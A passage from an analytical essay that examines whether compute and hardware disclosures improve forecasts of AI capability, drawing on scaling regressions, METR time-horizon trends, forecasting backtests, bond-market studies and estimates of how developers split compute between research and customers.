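| Individual model | −1.3 | −0.7 |
| Total as printed | +2.5 | +2.5 |
| Total implied by the two scores | +2.5 | +1.8 |

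In the comparison with GPT-4.5, compute accounts for more than the entire gain, because GPT-4.5 did worse than expected from its compute. This is the best evidence in the study for the hardware view, but it assumes the same $\beta_c$ for models of every size. When Mertens and colleagues fitted only the larger half of the major developers' models, $\beta_c$ fell to 0.47, and for the smaller half it was 1.10. With 0.47, compute still explains about two-thirds of the gain (1.7 of the 2.5 points), but a forecaster who relied on the full-sample slope would expect too much from the next tenfold increase in compute.

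The comparison with DeepSeek V3 contains an error. Its four contributions add up to 1.2, but the two scores differ by 1.8, and the printed total is 2.5, the same as in the other comparison.

Mertens and colleagues used the equation to explain past scores and did not forecast new ones. They fitted it to all the models at once and held none back to test it on. Forecasting would also require the next period's shared-progress term and the efficiency of each new model, which are unknown until developers have released that period's models. The 809 models also amount to fewer independent cases, since most are variants of about 211 base models and take their token counts from those base models.

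The equation also has no term for hardware, so a developer's chips can affect the result only through the size of its training runs. The study therefore supports the hardware view only if developers with more chips also do larger training runs. GPT-5 is a prominent exception, since it apparently took much less training compute than GPT-4.5. Epoch AI thought OpenAI had probably used more compute to develop GPT-5, counting experiments, which would make R&D compute a better guide than the final run in that case.

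### Are the compute estimates circular?

Developers of closed models rarely publish parameter or token counts. Mertens and colleagues took these counts for 16 models from the website LifeArchitect.ai. If the site had inferred them from benchmark scores, a correlation between compute and scores would partly reflect the assumption behind those estimates that the two are related.

Alan D. Thompson (2026), who runs the site and is not the Thompson who co-wrote the study, bases his estimates partly on benchmark scores. He considers the jump in scores between generations of a model, and names MMLU-Pro, the test used in the study, as an example. He also uses prices, chip supply, news reports, comparison with open models and private conversations at several laboratories. He described this method two months after the study appeared and may have worked differently when he made the earlier estimates.

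Thompson's parameter counts have some support. He estimated that Grok-3 and Grok-4 had 3 trillion parameters each, and xAI's chief executive later gave the same figure. But training compute also depends on the number of training tokens. Thompson first estimates that number by multiplying his parameter count by a typical ratio of tokens per parameter, then adjusts it using other evidence. Before that adjustment, an error that doubles the parameter count also doubles the token estimate, and so quadruples the compute estimate.

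For a study of Chinese models, Epoch AI also used benchmark results to infer the compute of 11 important models for which it had no figures, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Epoch AI's *Estimation* describes how it fits a curve of score against compute for models with known compute, then reads off the compute that matches the score of the model in question. Epoch labels these estimates and warns researchers to exclude them when studying how benchmarks relate to compute. The estimates probably did not enter the work of Mertens and colleagues, who calculated compute themselves from parameters and tokens.

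Only 16 of the 809 models have estimates from LifeArchitect.ai, so circularity can hardly explain the 32%. Circularity matters more at the frontier, because GPT-4.5 is one of the 16. Mertens and colleagues put its training compute at about 4 × 10²⁷ FLOP, roughly ten times Epoch's estimate. Using Epoch's estimate with the same slope reduces the contribution of compute from 2.9 to 2.1, which is still most of the gain.

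The rerun without the 16 models was supposed to settle the matter, and Mertens and colleagues found that compute remained the main source of progress at the frontier. But it has a different problem. DeepSeek V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters on each token, and Epoch counts only those active parameters when it calculates compute. DeepSeek has published figures of 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and 14.8 trillion tokens. The two ways of counting give

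$$6 \times (671 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 6.0 \times 10^{25},$$

$$6 \times (37 \times 10^{9}) \times (14.8 \times 10^{12}) \approx 3.3 \times 10^{24}.$$

Mertens and colleagues list 10²⁵·⁸, which matches the first calculation and is about 18 times too high. With the corrected figure and the same slope, compute contributes about 0.5 points of the 1.8-point gain instead of 1.5. This correction is rough, because recounting every mixture-of-experts model would change the slope too. Still, with the figures that avoid the circular estimates, compute no longer looks like the main reason DeepSeek V3 was better than Llama 2 70B.

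### A model that links compute growth to progress

In *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025) came closer to forecasting from hardware by asking what would happen to METR's time horizon if growth in R&D compute slowed.

Their model has two equations. In the first, the time horizon $Y$ depends on training compute $C$ multiplied by the quality of algorithms $A$:

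$$Y = F(AC).$$

If algorithms become twice as good, the developer gets the same result as if it had twice the compute. In the second equation, algorithms improve through experiments, which use an amount of compute $E$:

$$\frac{dA}{dt} \propto A^{1-\beta} E^{\lambda}, \qquad \lambda, \beta > 0.$$

More experiments bring faster progress, and the exponent $\beta$ makes each further percentage improvement harder to find as algorithms get better.

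Write $g_X$ for the proportional growth rate of any quantity $X$. Differentiating the logarithm of the first equation gives

$$g_Y = \gamma\,(g_C + g_A), \qquad \gamma = \frac{\partial \log Y}{\partial \log C},$$

where $\gamma$ is the percentage by which the horizon lengthens when training compute rises by 1% and algorithms stay the same. Dividing the second equation by $A$ gives the growth rate of algorithms:

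$$g_A \propto A^{-\beta} E^{\lambda}.$$

If experimental compute grows steadily, $g_A$ settles at a constant value. The right side must then stop changing, which requires $\lambda g_E = \beta g_A$, so

$$g_A = \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\, g_E.$$

Whitfill and colleagues then assumed that developers divide R&D compute $R = C + E$ between training and experiments in constant proportions. That makes $C$, $E$ and $R$ all grow at the same rate, and substituting gives

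$$g_Y = \gamma\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\right) g_R.$$

The last step uses the record from 2019 to 2025, when METR's horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute both grew at roughly constant rates. If $g_Y$ and $g_R$ were both constant, $\gamma$ must have been constant too, so $F$ is a power law. Everything multiplying $g_R$ is then constant, so the horizon's growth rate is proportional to that of R&D compute and halves if compute growth halves.

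The derivation is clean, but much of the result comes from the second equation, which leaves out researchers. Whitfill and colleagues assumed that compute, not labour, limits the discovery of better algorithms. They acknowledged that others dispute this, and that it rules out a runaway in which AI systems improve their successors without more chips. They also tried a version in which experiments need both compute and labour $L$:

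$$g_Y = \gamma\left[\left(1 + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}(1-\alpha)\right) g_R + \frac{\lambda}{\beta}\,\alpha\, g_L\right].$$

Halving compute growth would cut growth in the horizon by about 45%, instead of 50%, if $\gamma = 0.454$, $\lambda/\beta = 0.95$, the labour share $\alpha$ is 0.67 and OpenAI's staff grows 1.6-fold a year.

History also can't show that compute was responsible, because the calendar would fit the horizon's steady growth equally well.

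### The check on Llama and Qwen

Whitfill and colleagues therefore looked for cases where compute varies but algorithms don't. Meta's Llama 3.1 and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 each come in several sizes that the developers trained in nearly the same way. If $F$ is a power law, a plot of the logarithm of the horizon against the logarithm of training compute should be a straight line within each family, with the same slope in both.

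They ran the Llama models on METR's tasks, though less carefully than METR usually does, and inferred the horizon for the other data points from benchmark scores. They then fitted one slope to all 30 points, with a separate intercept for each combination of model family and benchmark. The shared slope explained 90.6% of the variation that remained after accounting for those intercepts, over about four orders of magnitude of compute.

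The line flattened at the top, possibly because Meta trained its small and large models on the same text. A large model trained on too little text wastes compute. Whitfill and colleagues adjusted for this by calculating the least compute that would have reached the same loss, and R² rose to 0.949. A curve that bends downwards fitted better still, with an R² of 0.972. They considered the evidence consistent with their theory but not decisive.

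The slope of 0.454 means that ten times more training compute makes the horizon about 2.8 times longer. This check supports only the first equation. Algorithms stay the same within a family of models, so the check can't show whether more experimental compute leads to better algorithms. With $\lambda/\beta = 0.95$, nearly half of the predicted effect of compute comes from better algorithms.

### The forecast of a slowdown

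Whitfill and colleagues converted OpenAI's press-reported projections of its compute spending up to 2030 from dollars into computation. On those projections, compute keeps growing at close to its past rate until about 2028, then more slowly. To forecast horizon growth, they multiplied each year's expected compute growth by the past ratio of horizon growth to compute growth.

If the old trend continued, models would reach a 50% success rate on month-long tasks in 2029, but with the slowdown they would reach it in 2033. For an 80% success rate, the delay is seven years. Harder milestones are delayed longer because developers would still be working towards them when compute growth slows. Allowing for the downward bend in the Llama and Qwen data also lengthens the delays, from two years to seven for week-long tasks at 50%. Whitfill and colleagues described the scenario as mainly illustrative.

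This is the best example so far of how compute figures could predict a slowdown, but it depends entirely on the ratio between the two growth rates staying the same.

### Does proportionality survive the later data?

More recent figures allow a rough test. Whitfill and colleagues found that the horizon and OpenAI's R&D compute had grown at nearly the same rate, so the ratio is close to 1. A seven-month doubling time multiplies the horizon by 3.3 each year, and R&D compute should have grown by about as much. If the ratio still holds, any year's growth in compute gives a predicted doubling time:

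$$T \approx \frac{12 \ln 2}{\ln(\text{annual growth in compute})} \text{ months}.$$

OpenAI's compute in use grew about 3.7-fold in 2024, a doubling time of 6.3 months. Its growth in 2025 depends on the estimation method and on whether one counts all compute or only R&D compute. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI spent about $3 billion on training compute, $1 billion on research compute and $1.8 billion on running models for customers in 2024, so about 69% went to R&D. In 2025 the R&D share fell to about half, so the growth factor for R&D compute was only about 72% of the growth factor for all compute.

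| OpenAI's compute in 2025 | Growth | Predicted doubling time of the horizon |
|---|---|---|
| All compute in use, estimated from power | 4.5-fold | 5.5 months |
| All compute in use, estimated from spending | 3.2-fold | 7.1 months |
| R&D compute, estimated from power | about 3.3-fold | 7 months |
| R&D compute, estimated from spending | about 2.3-fold | about 10 months |

The horizon has doubled faster than any of these. METR (2026) put the doubling time since 2023 at 131 days, or 4.3 months, on its newer set of tasks. At that pace the horizon grows about sevenfold a year, so R&D compute would have had to grow about sevenfold too.

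Some of the gap may come from the tasks METR used to measure capability. On its older tasks, the doubling time over the same period was 165 days (5.4 months), almost exactly the prediction in the most generous row of the table. The new tasks lowered METR's estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57% and raised its estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, which made the trend steeper even though the models had not changed.

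The most recent horizons are also very uncertain. METR estimates a horizon of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with an interval from 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) concluded in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the apparent acceleration in early 2026 might be a statistical artefact. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, using internal data from OpenAI and Google, that horizons on real work are much shorter than METR's trend implies, and that at OpenAI they grew much more slowly between June and October 2026.

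The generous row is hard to defend, though, because the theory concerns R&D compute, and OpenAI's R&D compute grew no faster in 2025 than it had historically. Even on METR's older tasks, the horizon grew faster than the theory predicts. A delay between buying chips and releasing models wouldn't explain the gap, because the 2025 horizons would then depend on the slower compute growth of 2024.

Faster growth in research labour could explain the difference only if effective labour grew between 35-fold and 70-fold a year, which is the growth needed for a doubling time of 131 days under the values that Whitfill and colleagues used. A change in how developers train models is a more plausible explanation. Epoch AI found that METR's trend sped up by about 40% in October 2024, around the time that reasoning models appeared and laboratories turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model practises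 tasks and learns from whether it succeeds. If this change explains the difference, either $\gamma$ rose or algorithms improved suddenly, and the theory doesn't allow for either.

Evidence from inside Anthropic supports the same conclusion for the following year. METR spent eleven weeks with the company's internal data, including data on compute. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that, on Anthropic's own index of benchmarks, the company's models had improved 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the preceding year and a half (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR was confident that faster growth in compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributed about 80% of the acceleration, with great uncertainty, to Anthropic's use of AI in its own research. Readers can't check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.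 If METR is right, AI assistants are now helping researchers discover algorithms faster, an effect that Whitfill and colleagues' second equation leaves out. The assistants run on chips, so compute may still matter in a way that the equation doesn't describe.

Capability progress is therefore probably not strictly proportional to compute growth. The weaker claim, that progress would slow if compute growth slowed and nothing else changed, is still plausible, and the Llama and Qwen results support it. But a forecaster who relied on a fixed ratio would have expected little or no acceleration in 2025.

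The faster pace also undermines the four-year delay in the forecast. A working month is about 167 hours, a little under four doublings from Claude Opus 4.6's 12 hours in February 2026. At 131 days per doubling, models would reach month-long tasks around the middle of 2027, or around the end of 2027 if the starting point is 5 hours, the bottom of METR's interval. Both dates fall before the slowdown in OpenAI's projections begins in 2028, so that slowdown could delay only longer tasks.

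## The case that dates, benchmarks and prices already say as much

If compute drives all progress and grows at a steady rate, extending the past trend in a straight line predicts capability perfectly. This simple case ignores both better algorithms and any developer that departs from its trend. Including them shows how much a compute figure could still add to the prediction.

### Why steady growth makes compute redundant

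Suppose a model's score $S$ depends on its training compute $C$ and its release date $t$, measured in years:

$$S = a + b \ln C + g\,t.$$

Here $b$ is the gain from more compute, and $g$ is the yearly gain at a fixed amount of compute, which comes from better algorithms and data. Suppose also that training compute follows a trend,

$$\ln C = c + k\,t + u,$$

where $k$ is the usual growth rate and $u$ is off-trend compute. Substituting gives

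$$S = (a + bc) + (bk + g)\,t + b\,u.$$

A forecaster who fits a straight line to past scores and dates recovers the slope $bk + g$ without knowing $b$, $k$ or $g$. That line already includes all the progress that came from steady growth in compute, so knowing the compute adds only $bu$.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* contains the numbers needed to work out how large $bu$ might be. One unit on its scale is about 24 points on the ECI. Within three families of Meta's Llama models, scores rose by an average of 0.168 units for each unit of $\ln C$, which is 4.0 ECI points. At fixed compute, the best models improved by 0.297 units a year, or 7.1 points. Epoch AI estimates that the training compute of frontier language models has grown four- to fivefold a year. At 4.5-fold, $k$ is 1.50, and the trend is

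$$bk + g = 4.0 \times 1.50 + 7.1 \approx 13.1 \text{ points a year}.$$

This matches the rise of 0.55 units a year in the best models' scores, largely because the paper calculated $g$ as the part of that rise that compute did not explain. Growth in compute accounts for 46% of progress in this example, and a forecaster who ignores compute still includes all of that progress in the forecast.

Suppose a developer trains a model with twice the compute that the trend implies. Then $u = \ln 2$, and the model should score $4.0 \times 0.69 \approx 2.8$ points above the line, which is about two and a half months of ordinary progress. The slope differed between the Llama families, and that range of slopes gives a gain of 2.0 to 3.3 points. Such a gain would be hard to see in a single model, since Epoch AI's interval for GPT-4's score is 12 points wide.

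OpenAI's actual surplus at the end of 2025 was much smaller, about 20% on Epoch's central estimates. If the whole surplus had gone into larger training runs, it would have added 0.7 points, or about three weeks of progress. The gain would have been smaller if OpenAI used some of the extra chips to serve customers.

Steady growth also makes $b$ hard to estimate from the best models, so *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, like Whitfill and colleagues, measured the effect of compute within model families. Adding compute to a forecasting equation with a poor estimate of $b$ can make the forecasts worse.

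### Compute against date in a backtest

The first attempts to predict benchmark scores used compute alone, according to *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025). In 2024, Owen related training compute to scores on BIG-Bench, a large collection of language tasks, and could predict the overall score but not the scores on individual tasks. The same year, Ruan and colleagues found that a single dimension, the first principal component (PC-1) of a table of models' benchmark scores, explained about 80% of the variation, and they treated it as a measure of general capability. Their method could predict scores from compute within a particular family of models, but it did not account for better algorithms in later families, so it would have underestimated future models.

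Pimpale and colleagues then tested compute and release date against each other. They used 38 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public table of results for models that anyone can download, and tried to predict scores on its six benchmarks. Their simplest methods fitted an S-shaped curve directly to compute or to date:

$$y = \sigma(\alpha + \beta x),$$

where $x$ is the date or the logarithm of compute and $y$ is the score. The other methods had an intermediate step. They used a straight line to predict a general measure of capability from $x$, then an S-shaped curve to turn that measure into a score. The intermediate measure was either PC-1 or the model's Elo rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. Two inputs and three routes make six methods.

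Like Whitfill and colleagues, they first replaced each model's compute with the minimum needed to reach the same loss, because developers often train small models, which are cheaper to run, on far more text than is efficient.

For the backtest, they put the models in order of release and divided them into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method on the earliest group and predicted the next, then fitted it on the first two groups and predicted the third, and so on. Before testing the full methods, they checked how well each quantity predicted the scores of all later models when the forecaster already knew that quantity for the model in question:

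| What the forecaster knows about the model | Average error |
|---|---|
| PC-1, from its results on the other benchmarks | 0.068 |
| Elo rating | 0.080 |
| Training compute | 0.102 |
| Release date | 0.146 |

Scores run from 0 to 1, so an error of 0.102 is about ten percentage points. Compute predicted scores clearly better than date did, but other benchmark results predicted them better than either. Once someone has tested a released model on some benchmarks, its compute is a comparatively poor guide to its scores on the rest. Before release, forecasters have no such results and have to start from compute or the date.

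The test of the full methods counted errors only for frontier models:

| Intermediate step | Error starting from compute | Error starting from date |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.119 | 0.125 |
| Elo rating | 0.197 | 0.095 |
| PC-1 | 0.105 | 0.082 |

Here the best method started from the date. The algebra suggests why the order changed. Across all 38 models, off-trend compute varies widely because developers release models of many sizes in the same month, so the date can't distinguish a small model from a large one. Frontier models released around the same time differ less in compute. Their dates also reflect gains from better algorithms, which compute figures miss. Pimpale and colleagues suggested that the release date works as a combined measure of algorithms and compute, especially at the frontier.

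The result is weaker than the gap between 0.082 and 0.105 suggests. Without an intermediate step, compute did slightly better than date. The two columns also probably cover partly different models. With date as the input, Pimpale and colleagues counted a model as frontier if no earlier model had scored higher. With compute as the input, they counted it if no model with less compute had scored higher, which also selects small, efficient models that were far from the best of their time.

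The backtest had few frontier models to test on, and some test periods lasted only two months. The compute figures covered the main training run and left out later training and the compute a model uses to reason before it answers. Reasoning models were just appearing, so the backtest provides little evidence about them.

The backtest shows that a good fit does not guarantee accurate predictions. Among frontier models, a straight line relating compute to Elo had an $R^2$ above 0.91, yet the method that used this line had the largest error of the six.

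None of the six methods Pimpale and colleagues tested used compute and date together, which is the main gap in their evidence on whether compute is redundant. They showed which input worked better alone, but compute could work less well alone and still improve a forecast that already included the date. They also used the training compute of single models, not developers' hardware.

### How the forecast for January 2026 turned out

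Pimpale and colleagues then forecast three harder benchmarks by predicting Elo from release date and benchmark score from Elo. They could not have used compute, because most frontier developers no longer published it. The availability of release dates is a practical advantage separate from their accuracy, and it has grown as disclosure has declined.

One of the benchmarks was SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether models can fix real software faults. Scores on it depend heavily on the tools and instructions a model gets. In a simple set-up with a command line, a Python shell and a file editor, Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of the problems, while the best public system built on the same model solved 62%. Pimpale and colleagues therefore forecast scores for January 2026 of 54% with the simple set-up and 87% with the best available one.

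Anthropic reported 80.9% for Claude Opus 4.5 in November 2025, which was close to the best published result by January, so the higher forecast was about six points too high. That is good for a forecast made eleven months ahead, since the same method had an average error of 9.5 points in the backtest, often over much shorter periods. Pimpale and colleagues had worried that ignoring reasoning models would make their forecasts too cautious, but this one was slightly too optimistic. The 54% forecast is harder to judge because it applies only to their own simple set-up.

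This success shows that dates and ratings can produce a useful forecast. Compute might still have improved it, but nobody had the figures to make a forecast that used compute.

### A larger test that favours compute

In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) used several thousand open models to estimate the score that 98% of models with a given amount of training compute stay below, rather than to predict each model's score. They fitted this limit to the models from one period and tested it on those from the next. Most periods were three months long.

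A perfect limit would have 98% of the later models below it at every level of compute. The limits that used compute missed this target by an average of 2.2 percentage points, and a single limit for all models missed it by 3.6. But the single limit also ignored the date, so Zhang and colleagues compared compute with no information at all. They also tested only levels of compute that had appeared in the earlier period, and forecasting the next frontier model usually requires going beyond those levels.

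On four of their six benchmarks, including the knowledge test MMLU-Pro, the limit at a given level of compute hardly changed from one period to the next. So $g$ was close to zero over those months, and better scores had to come from more compute. A date trend predicts scores on such a benchmark only while compute keeps growing at its usual rate.

By contrast, Zhang and colleagues estimated that the limit on a hard mathematics test rose from 3% to 94% for a model with 13 billion parameters between the earliest and latest dates in their data. A compute figure from the start of that period would have given little idea of what small models could later do. The case that compute disclosures are redundant therefore depends on the benchmark as well as on how steadily compute grows.

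### Scores can reveal a change of pace

A forecast based on dates can change a great deal depending on which years the trend includes. Kwa and colleagues fitted their data from 2019 onwards and estimated that models would reach month-long tasks around mid-2029. Using only the 2024 and 2025 trend moved the estimate to around 2027. The researchers had low confidence in the faster trend because it rested on seven frontier models.

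*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tested a forecast as of September 2024, a deliberately hard date because reasoning models were just arriving. A straight line through the earlier scores slightly underestimated progress over the following year. Every model that set a new record after October 2024 was a reasoning model, so the extra progress probably came from a new way of training models, which compute figures would not have revealed.

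The same paper examined how soon scores alone can reveal an acceleration. In simulations where progress suddenly doubled in speed, its method detected the change within two or three months under realistic conditions. But it also gave a false alarm in an average of 38% of simulations with no acceleration. Applied to the real scores, the method found a change in April 2024, from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year, just short of the doubling it was meant to detect.

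Benchmark scores can signal a large change fairly quickly, but they also produce many false alarms. Compute figures might help distinguish real accelerations from false alarms, since an apparent acceleration is more believable if compute has also risen above its trend.

### What market prices have anticipated

Investors have money at stake and can read every public statement about chips and data centres. If markets work well, prices should already reflect what those statements imply about future models. This argument is theoretical, and there is little evidence that prices have predicted capability.

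According to Epoch AI, Nvidia's AI-related sales rose more than fourfold in 2023 and then grew by about 70% a year. The jump came before benchmark scores began rising faster in 2024, but after the launch of ChatGPT set off the investment boom, so a better product led to more chip purchases. Because this is only one episode, and reasoning models could also explain the faster gains, nobody can tell whether the jump in sales was an early sign of them.

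Capital spending is closer to a forecast of total computing capacity. The largest cloud companies have raised it by about 70% a year, and chips have become about 30% more cost-effective each year. Together, these rates imply that the amount of new compute installed should grow about 2.2-fold a year. Epoch AI estimates that it grew 2.7-fold in 2025. Spending was therefore a roughly accurate guide to growth across the industry, but it doesn't show which developer will use the chips. Like compute, spending that grows by a steady 70% a year also adds little to what the date already predicts.

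The rental price of chips rose by about 30% in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI thinks the most likely cause was Anthropic and OpenAI rushing to secure capacity as demand for their coding models surged. If so, the price reflected the success of models already on the market. It may also have reflected plans for larger ones, but we can't separate the two effects using the price alone.

Bond prices have received the most careful study. *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI* (Andrews and Farboodi, 2025) examines yields on US government bonds around releases of major AI models. A bond's yield is the annual return to someone who buys at today's price, so it falls when the price rises. In theory, long-term yields should rise on news that AI will make people much richer or that it might kill everyone, because either prospect gives people less reason to save.

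The first version of Andrews and Farboodi's paper covered releases in 2023 and 2024, and the July 2026 revision covers 30 release dates from November 2022 to December 2025. Bond yields fell around the releases, by more than a tenth of a percentage point at some maturities, and stayed lower for weeks. To see which releases mattered, Andrews and Farboodi used forecasts from Metaculus, a public forecasting website. They called a release good news for AI progress if the median forecast date for general AI moved earlier around the release, and bad news if the date moved later.

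They used two methods to check whether chance could explain the falls. One replaced the real release dates with random dates from the same years. The other kept the dates and shifted the yields forwards or backwards in time. The table gives the probability that, if releases had no effect, changes would be at least as large as those observed, after a correction for testing many kinds of bond.

| Releases | Random dates, 15 trading days either side | Random dates, 30 days | Shifted yields, 15 days | Shifted yields, 30 days |
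|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 30 | 0.039 | 0.132 | 0.080 | 0.150 |
| 17 with good news | 0.007 | 0.040 | 0.030 | 0.120 |
| 13 with bad news | 0.976 | 0.744 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

The evidence is fairly strong for good-news releases over the shorter window and weaker over the longer one. The more Metaculus forecasts shifted towards earlier general AI, the more yields tended to fall. The direction of this pattern stayed the same when Andrews and Farboodi dropped any one, two or three releases, and when they controlled for economic surprises, market volatility and the tone of the news.

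Bond prices gave forecasters at best two or three weeks' notice of a release, since yields began to fall 10 to 15 trading days before it. Some outsiders had seen the models by then. METR, for example, received a version of GPT-4.5 a week before the public did.

Even that notice would be hard to use, because yields move for many reasons and the pattern appears only after averaging over many releases. Andrews and Farboodi also sorted the releases using Metaculus forecasts from before and after each one, which a trader could not have done in advance. They tested whether markets react to new models, not whether yields predict a model's benchmark scores.

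It is also unclear why bond yields fell. In a simple economic model, the average fall implies that investors lowered their forecast of annual consumption growth by about 0.05 percentage points, or lowered the annual probability of an extreme outcome, such as human extinction or the end of scarcity, by about 0.1 points. It would be odd for good news about AI progress to have either effect. Andrews and Farboodi discuss other explanations, including that AI gains may go mainly to wealthy people who save much of them and buy safe bonds. Björkegren, in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025), found that yields fall around releases of closed models but rise around open ones. A forecaster therefore could not tell whether a fall in yields signalled faster AI progress, slower growth or the release of a closed model.

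Share prices were even less informative. The S&P 500 and Nvidia's shares mostly moved no differently near model release dates than near random dates. Investors may have anticipated the releases or thought a single model would make little difference to profits.

### When compute leaves its trend

The best reply to the argument from redundancy is that, although the algebra is right, the term $bu$ may not stay small. Off-trend compute was small while compute grew steadily. If growth slows permanently, compute falls further below its old trend every year, and a forecast based on dates becomes less and less accurate. Kwa and colleagues say that slower compute growth could slow the trend they measured. Compute figures would then be most useful during such a slowdown, even though past data give little reason to collect them.

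If the yearly growth of training compute halved from 4.5-fold to 2.25-fold, models would have half the compute that the old trend implied after one year, and a quarter after two. With the Llama slope of 4.0 points, the best score would fall behind the date forecast by 2.8 points a year, rising by 20.6 points over two years instead of 26.2.

The shortfall could be larger, because better algorithms may themselves depend on more compute. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) offers partly extrapolated evidence that two changes account for most algorithmic progress between 2017 and 2023. One was the switch from an older design called the LSTM to the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The other was a better balance between model size and the amount of training text. Both save more compute in larger training runs. Some of the progress that earlier studies attributed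 to the passage of time may therefore have come from the growth of compute.

In the extreme case, all of $g$ comes from compute growth. The slope $b$ is then $13.1 / 1.50 \approx 8.7$ points instead of 4.0, and halving the growth factor lowers progress by 6.0 points a year. The date forecast would then be about 12 points too high after two years, nearly a full year of normal progress. The slowdown model of Whitfill and colleagues is a version of this case because it treats progress as proportional to compute growth. While growth is steady, the two values of $b$ fit the record of the best models equally well.

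OpenAI's plans suggest a milder change. The company has forecast "low double-digit" gigawatts of capacity in 2027. If that means 12 GW at the end of the year, Epoch AI calculates that OpenAI's power capacity would grow about 2.5-fold a year, compared with roughly threefold before. If growth in training compute slowed in proportion, the best score would fall behind its trend by only 0.7 to 1.6 points a year. Epoch expects a harder limit once the leading developers use most of the world's AI chips. For their compute to keep quadrupling after that, the industry would have to more than double its capital spending every year, starting from perhaps $1 trillion in 2027.

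A forecaster would struggle to see the milder slowdown, from threefold to 2.5-fold growth in compute, in benchmark scores because it is far smaller than the doubling of pace that *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* tried to detect. Outside estimates of compute would not reliably reveal it either. Epoch AI's two methods put OpenAI's growth in 2025 at 3.2-fold and 4.5-fold, and the gap between those estimates is larger than the slowdown. OpenAI's own power figures are more precise, so continued disclosure could reveal a modest slowdown that outside estimates would miss.

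## The case that the use of compute matters more than the amount

More chips lead to a better model only if a developer gets to use them, gives them to research instead of customers, and puts the results of that research into a model. As a formula, the capacity that goes into final training runs is

$$T = H \times u \times r \times f,$$

where $H$ is the hardware a company owns, $u$ is the ratio of the compute its AI laboratory uses to $H$, $r$ is the share of that compute that goes to R&D, and $f$ is the share of R&D compute that goes to the final runs of released models. Someone who knows only $H$ can predict $T$ if the other three terms stay roughly constant. The case against hardware figures is that these terms change too much, and that models can improve a great deal even while $T$ falls.

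### Who uses the chips

When a developer rents chips, Epoch AI credits them to the cloud company in its ownership figures. Some chips pass through two companies on the way, since Microsoft rents capacity from smaller cloud firms and then rents it out to its own customers. OpenAI and Anthropic hardly appear in the ownership figures, although Epoch AI ranks them first and third by compute in use at the end of 2025:

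| Developer | Owned by the company (million H100e) | Used by the developer (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | very little | 1.74 |
| Google DeepMind | about 5 | 1.58 |
| Anthropic | very little | 1.19 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | about 2.3 | 1.00 |
| SpaceXAI | about 0.55 at its two main sites | 0.62 |

By these estimates, $u$ is about 0.3 for Google and 0.4 for Meta, partly because the ownership figures include chips that were not yet running. About half of Google's machine-learning compute goes to its cloud business. Meta has no cloud business, but the systems that choose which ads and posts to show are now large transformers. According to Epoch AI, outside estimates from mid-2025 were that these systems used about half of Meta's chips.

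Meta's ratio was probably changing by the end of that year. The company had made frontier AI a priority and had begun renting chips from Google, Oracle and CoreWeave, so its laboratory could gain compute without Meta buying chips.

SpaceXAI's ratio changed even more abruptly. When it was called xAI, it was the only major company devoted to AI models that owned most of the chips it used. The Colossus 1 rental then gave a competitor the use of capacity equal to nearly half of the company's end-2025 compute, while SpaceX's hardware holdings stayed the same.

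A forecaster can avoid most of these problems by using estimates of compute in use, but these are more uncertain. There are far fewer estimates of how developers divide that compute.

### How much goes to research

OpenAI's R&D share fell from roughly 70% in 2024 to about half in 2025. The 2024 share is 69% or 74%, depending on how research compute is counted. OpenAI reported $1 billion for it, which was one year's portion of a cost spread over "multiple years". Using that amount gives 69%. Epoch AI assumed two years and counted the full $2 billion, which raises R&D to $5 billion out of $6.8 billion, or 74%.

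Anthropic's share moved in the opposite direction. Tom's Hardware calculated from the company's S-1 that serving paying customers took at most 44% of its compute spending in the first half of 2025 and at most 27% a year later. Free access to its models took a small additional share, which left at least 51% for training, research and internal use in the first period and at least 66% in the second. Total compute spending grew 3.8-fold, while spending on training, research and internal use grew about fivefold.

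If $K$ is compute in use and $R = rK$ is R&D compute, then over any period

$$\frac{R_1}{R_0} = \frac{K_1}{K_0} \times \frac{r_1}{r_0}.$$

The last factor was about 0.7 for OpenAI and 1.3 for Anthropic. If both companies had increased their total compute equally, Anthropic's R&D compute would have grown by a factor about 1.8 times as large as OpenAI's. If training runs grew in step with R&D compute, the Llama slope of 4.0 ECI points per unit of log compute implies a difference of about 2.4 points, or a little over two months of normal progress.

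A change in the R&D share can therefore outweigh an unexpected change in the total. On Epoch's central estimates, OpenAI ended 2025 with about 20% more compute than its earlier growth implied. A forecaster who saw that surplus would have expected slightly faster progress. But the R&D share fell from 70% to 50%, so OpenAI's researchers had about 15% less compute than they would have had with total compute on trend and an unchanged share.

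The comparison between the two companies is rough because Anthropic's category includes its staff's everyday use of Claude, and the figures measure money, not chips. Anthropic runs its compute as one shared pool and doesn't disclose how it decides the split. It says customers want more compute than it can supply, so research and customers compete for the same chips, and the split could change quickly.

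### Most research compute goes to experiments

Before a final training run, developers use compute to test ideas on smaller models, generate training data and train models they never release. Epoch AI estimated that only about $500 million of OpenAI's $5 billion in R&D compute for 2024 went to the final runs of models it released or announced. Epoch counted models from the second quarter of 2024 to the first quarter of 2025, because developers train models some months before release.

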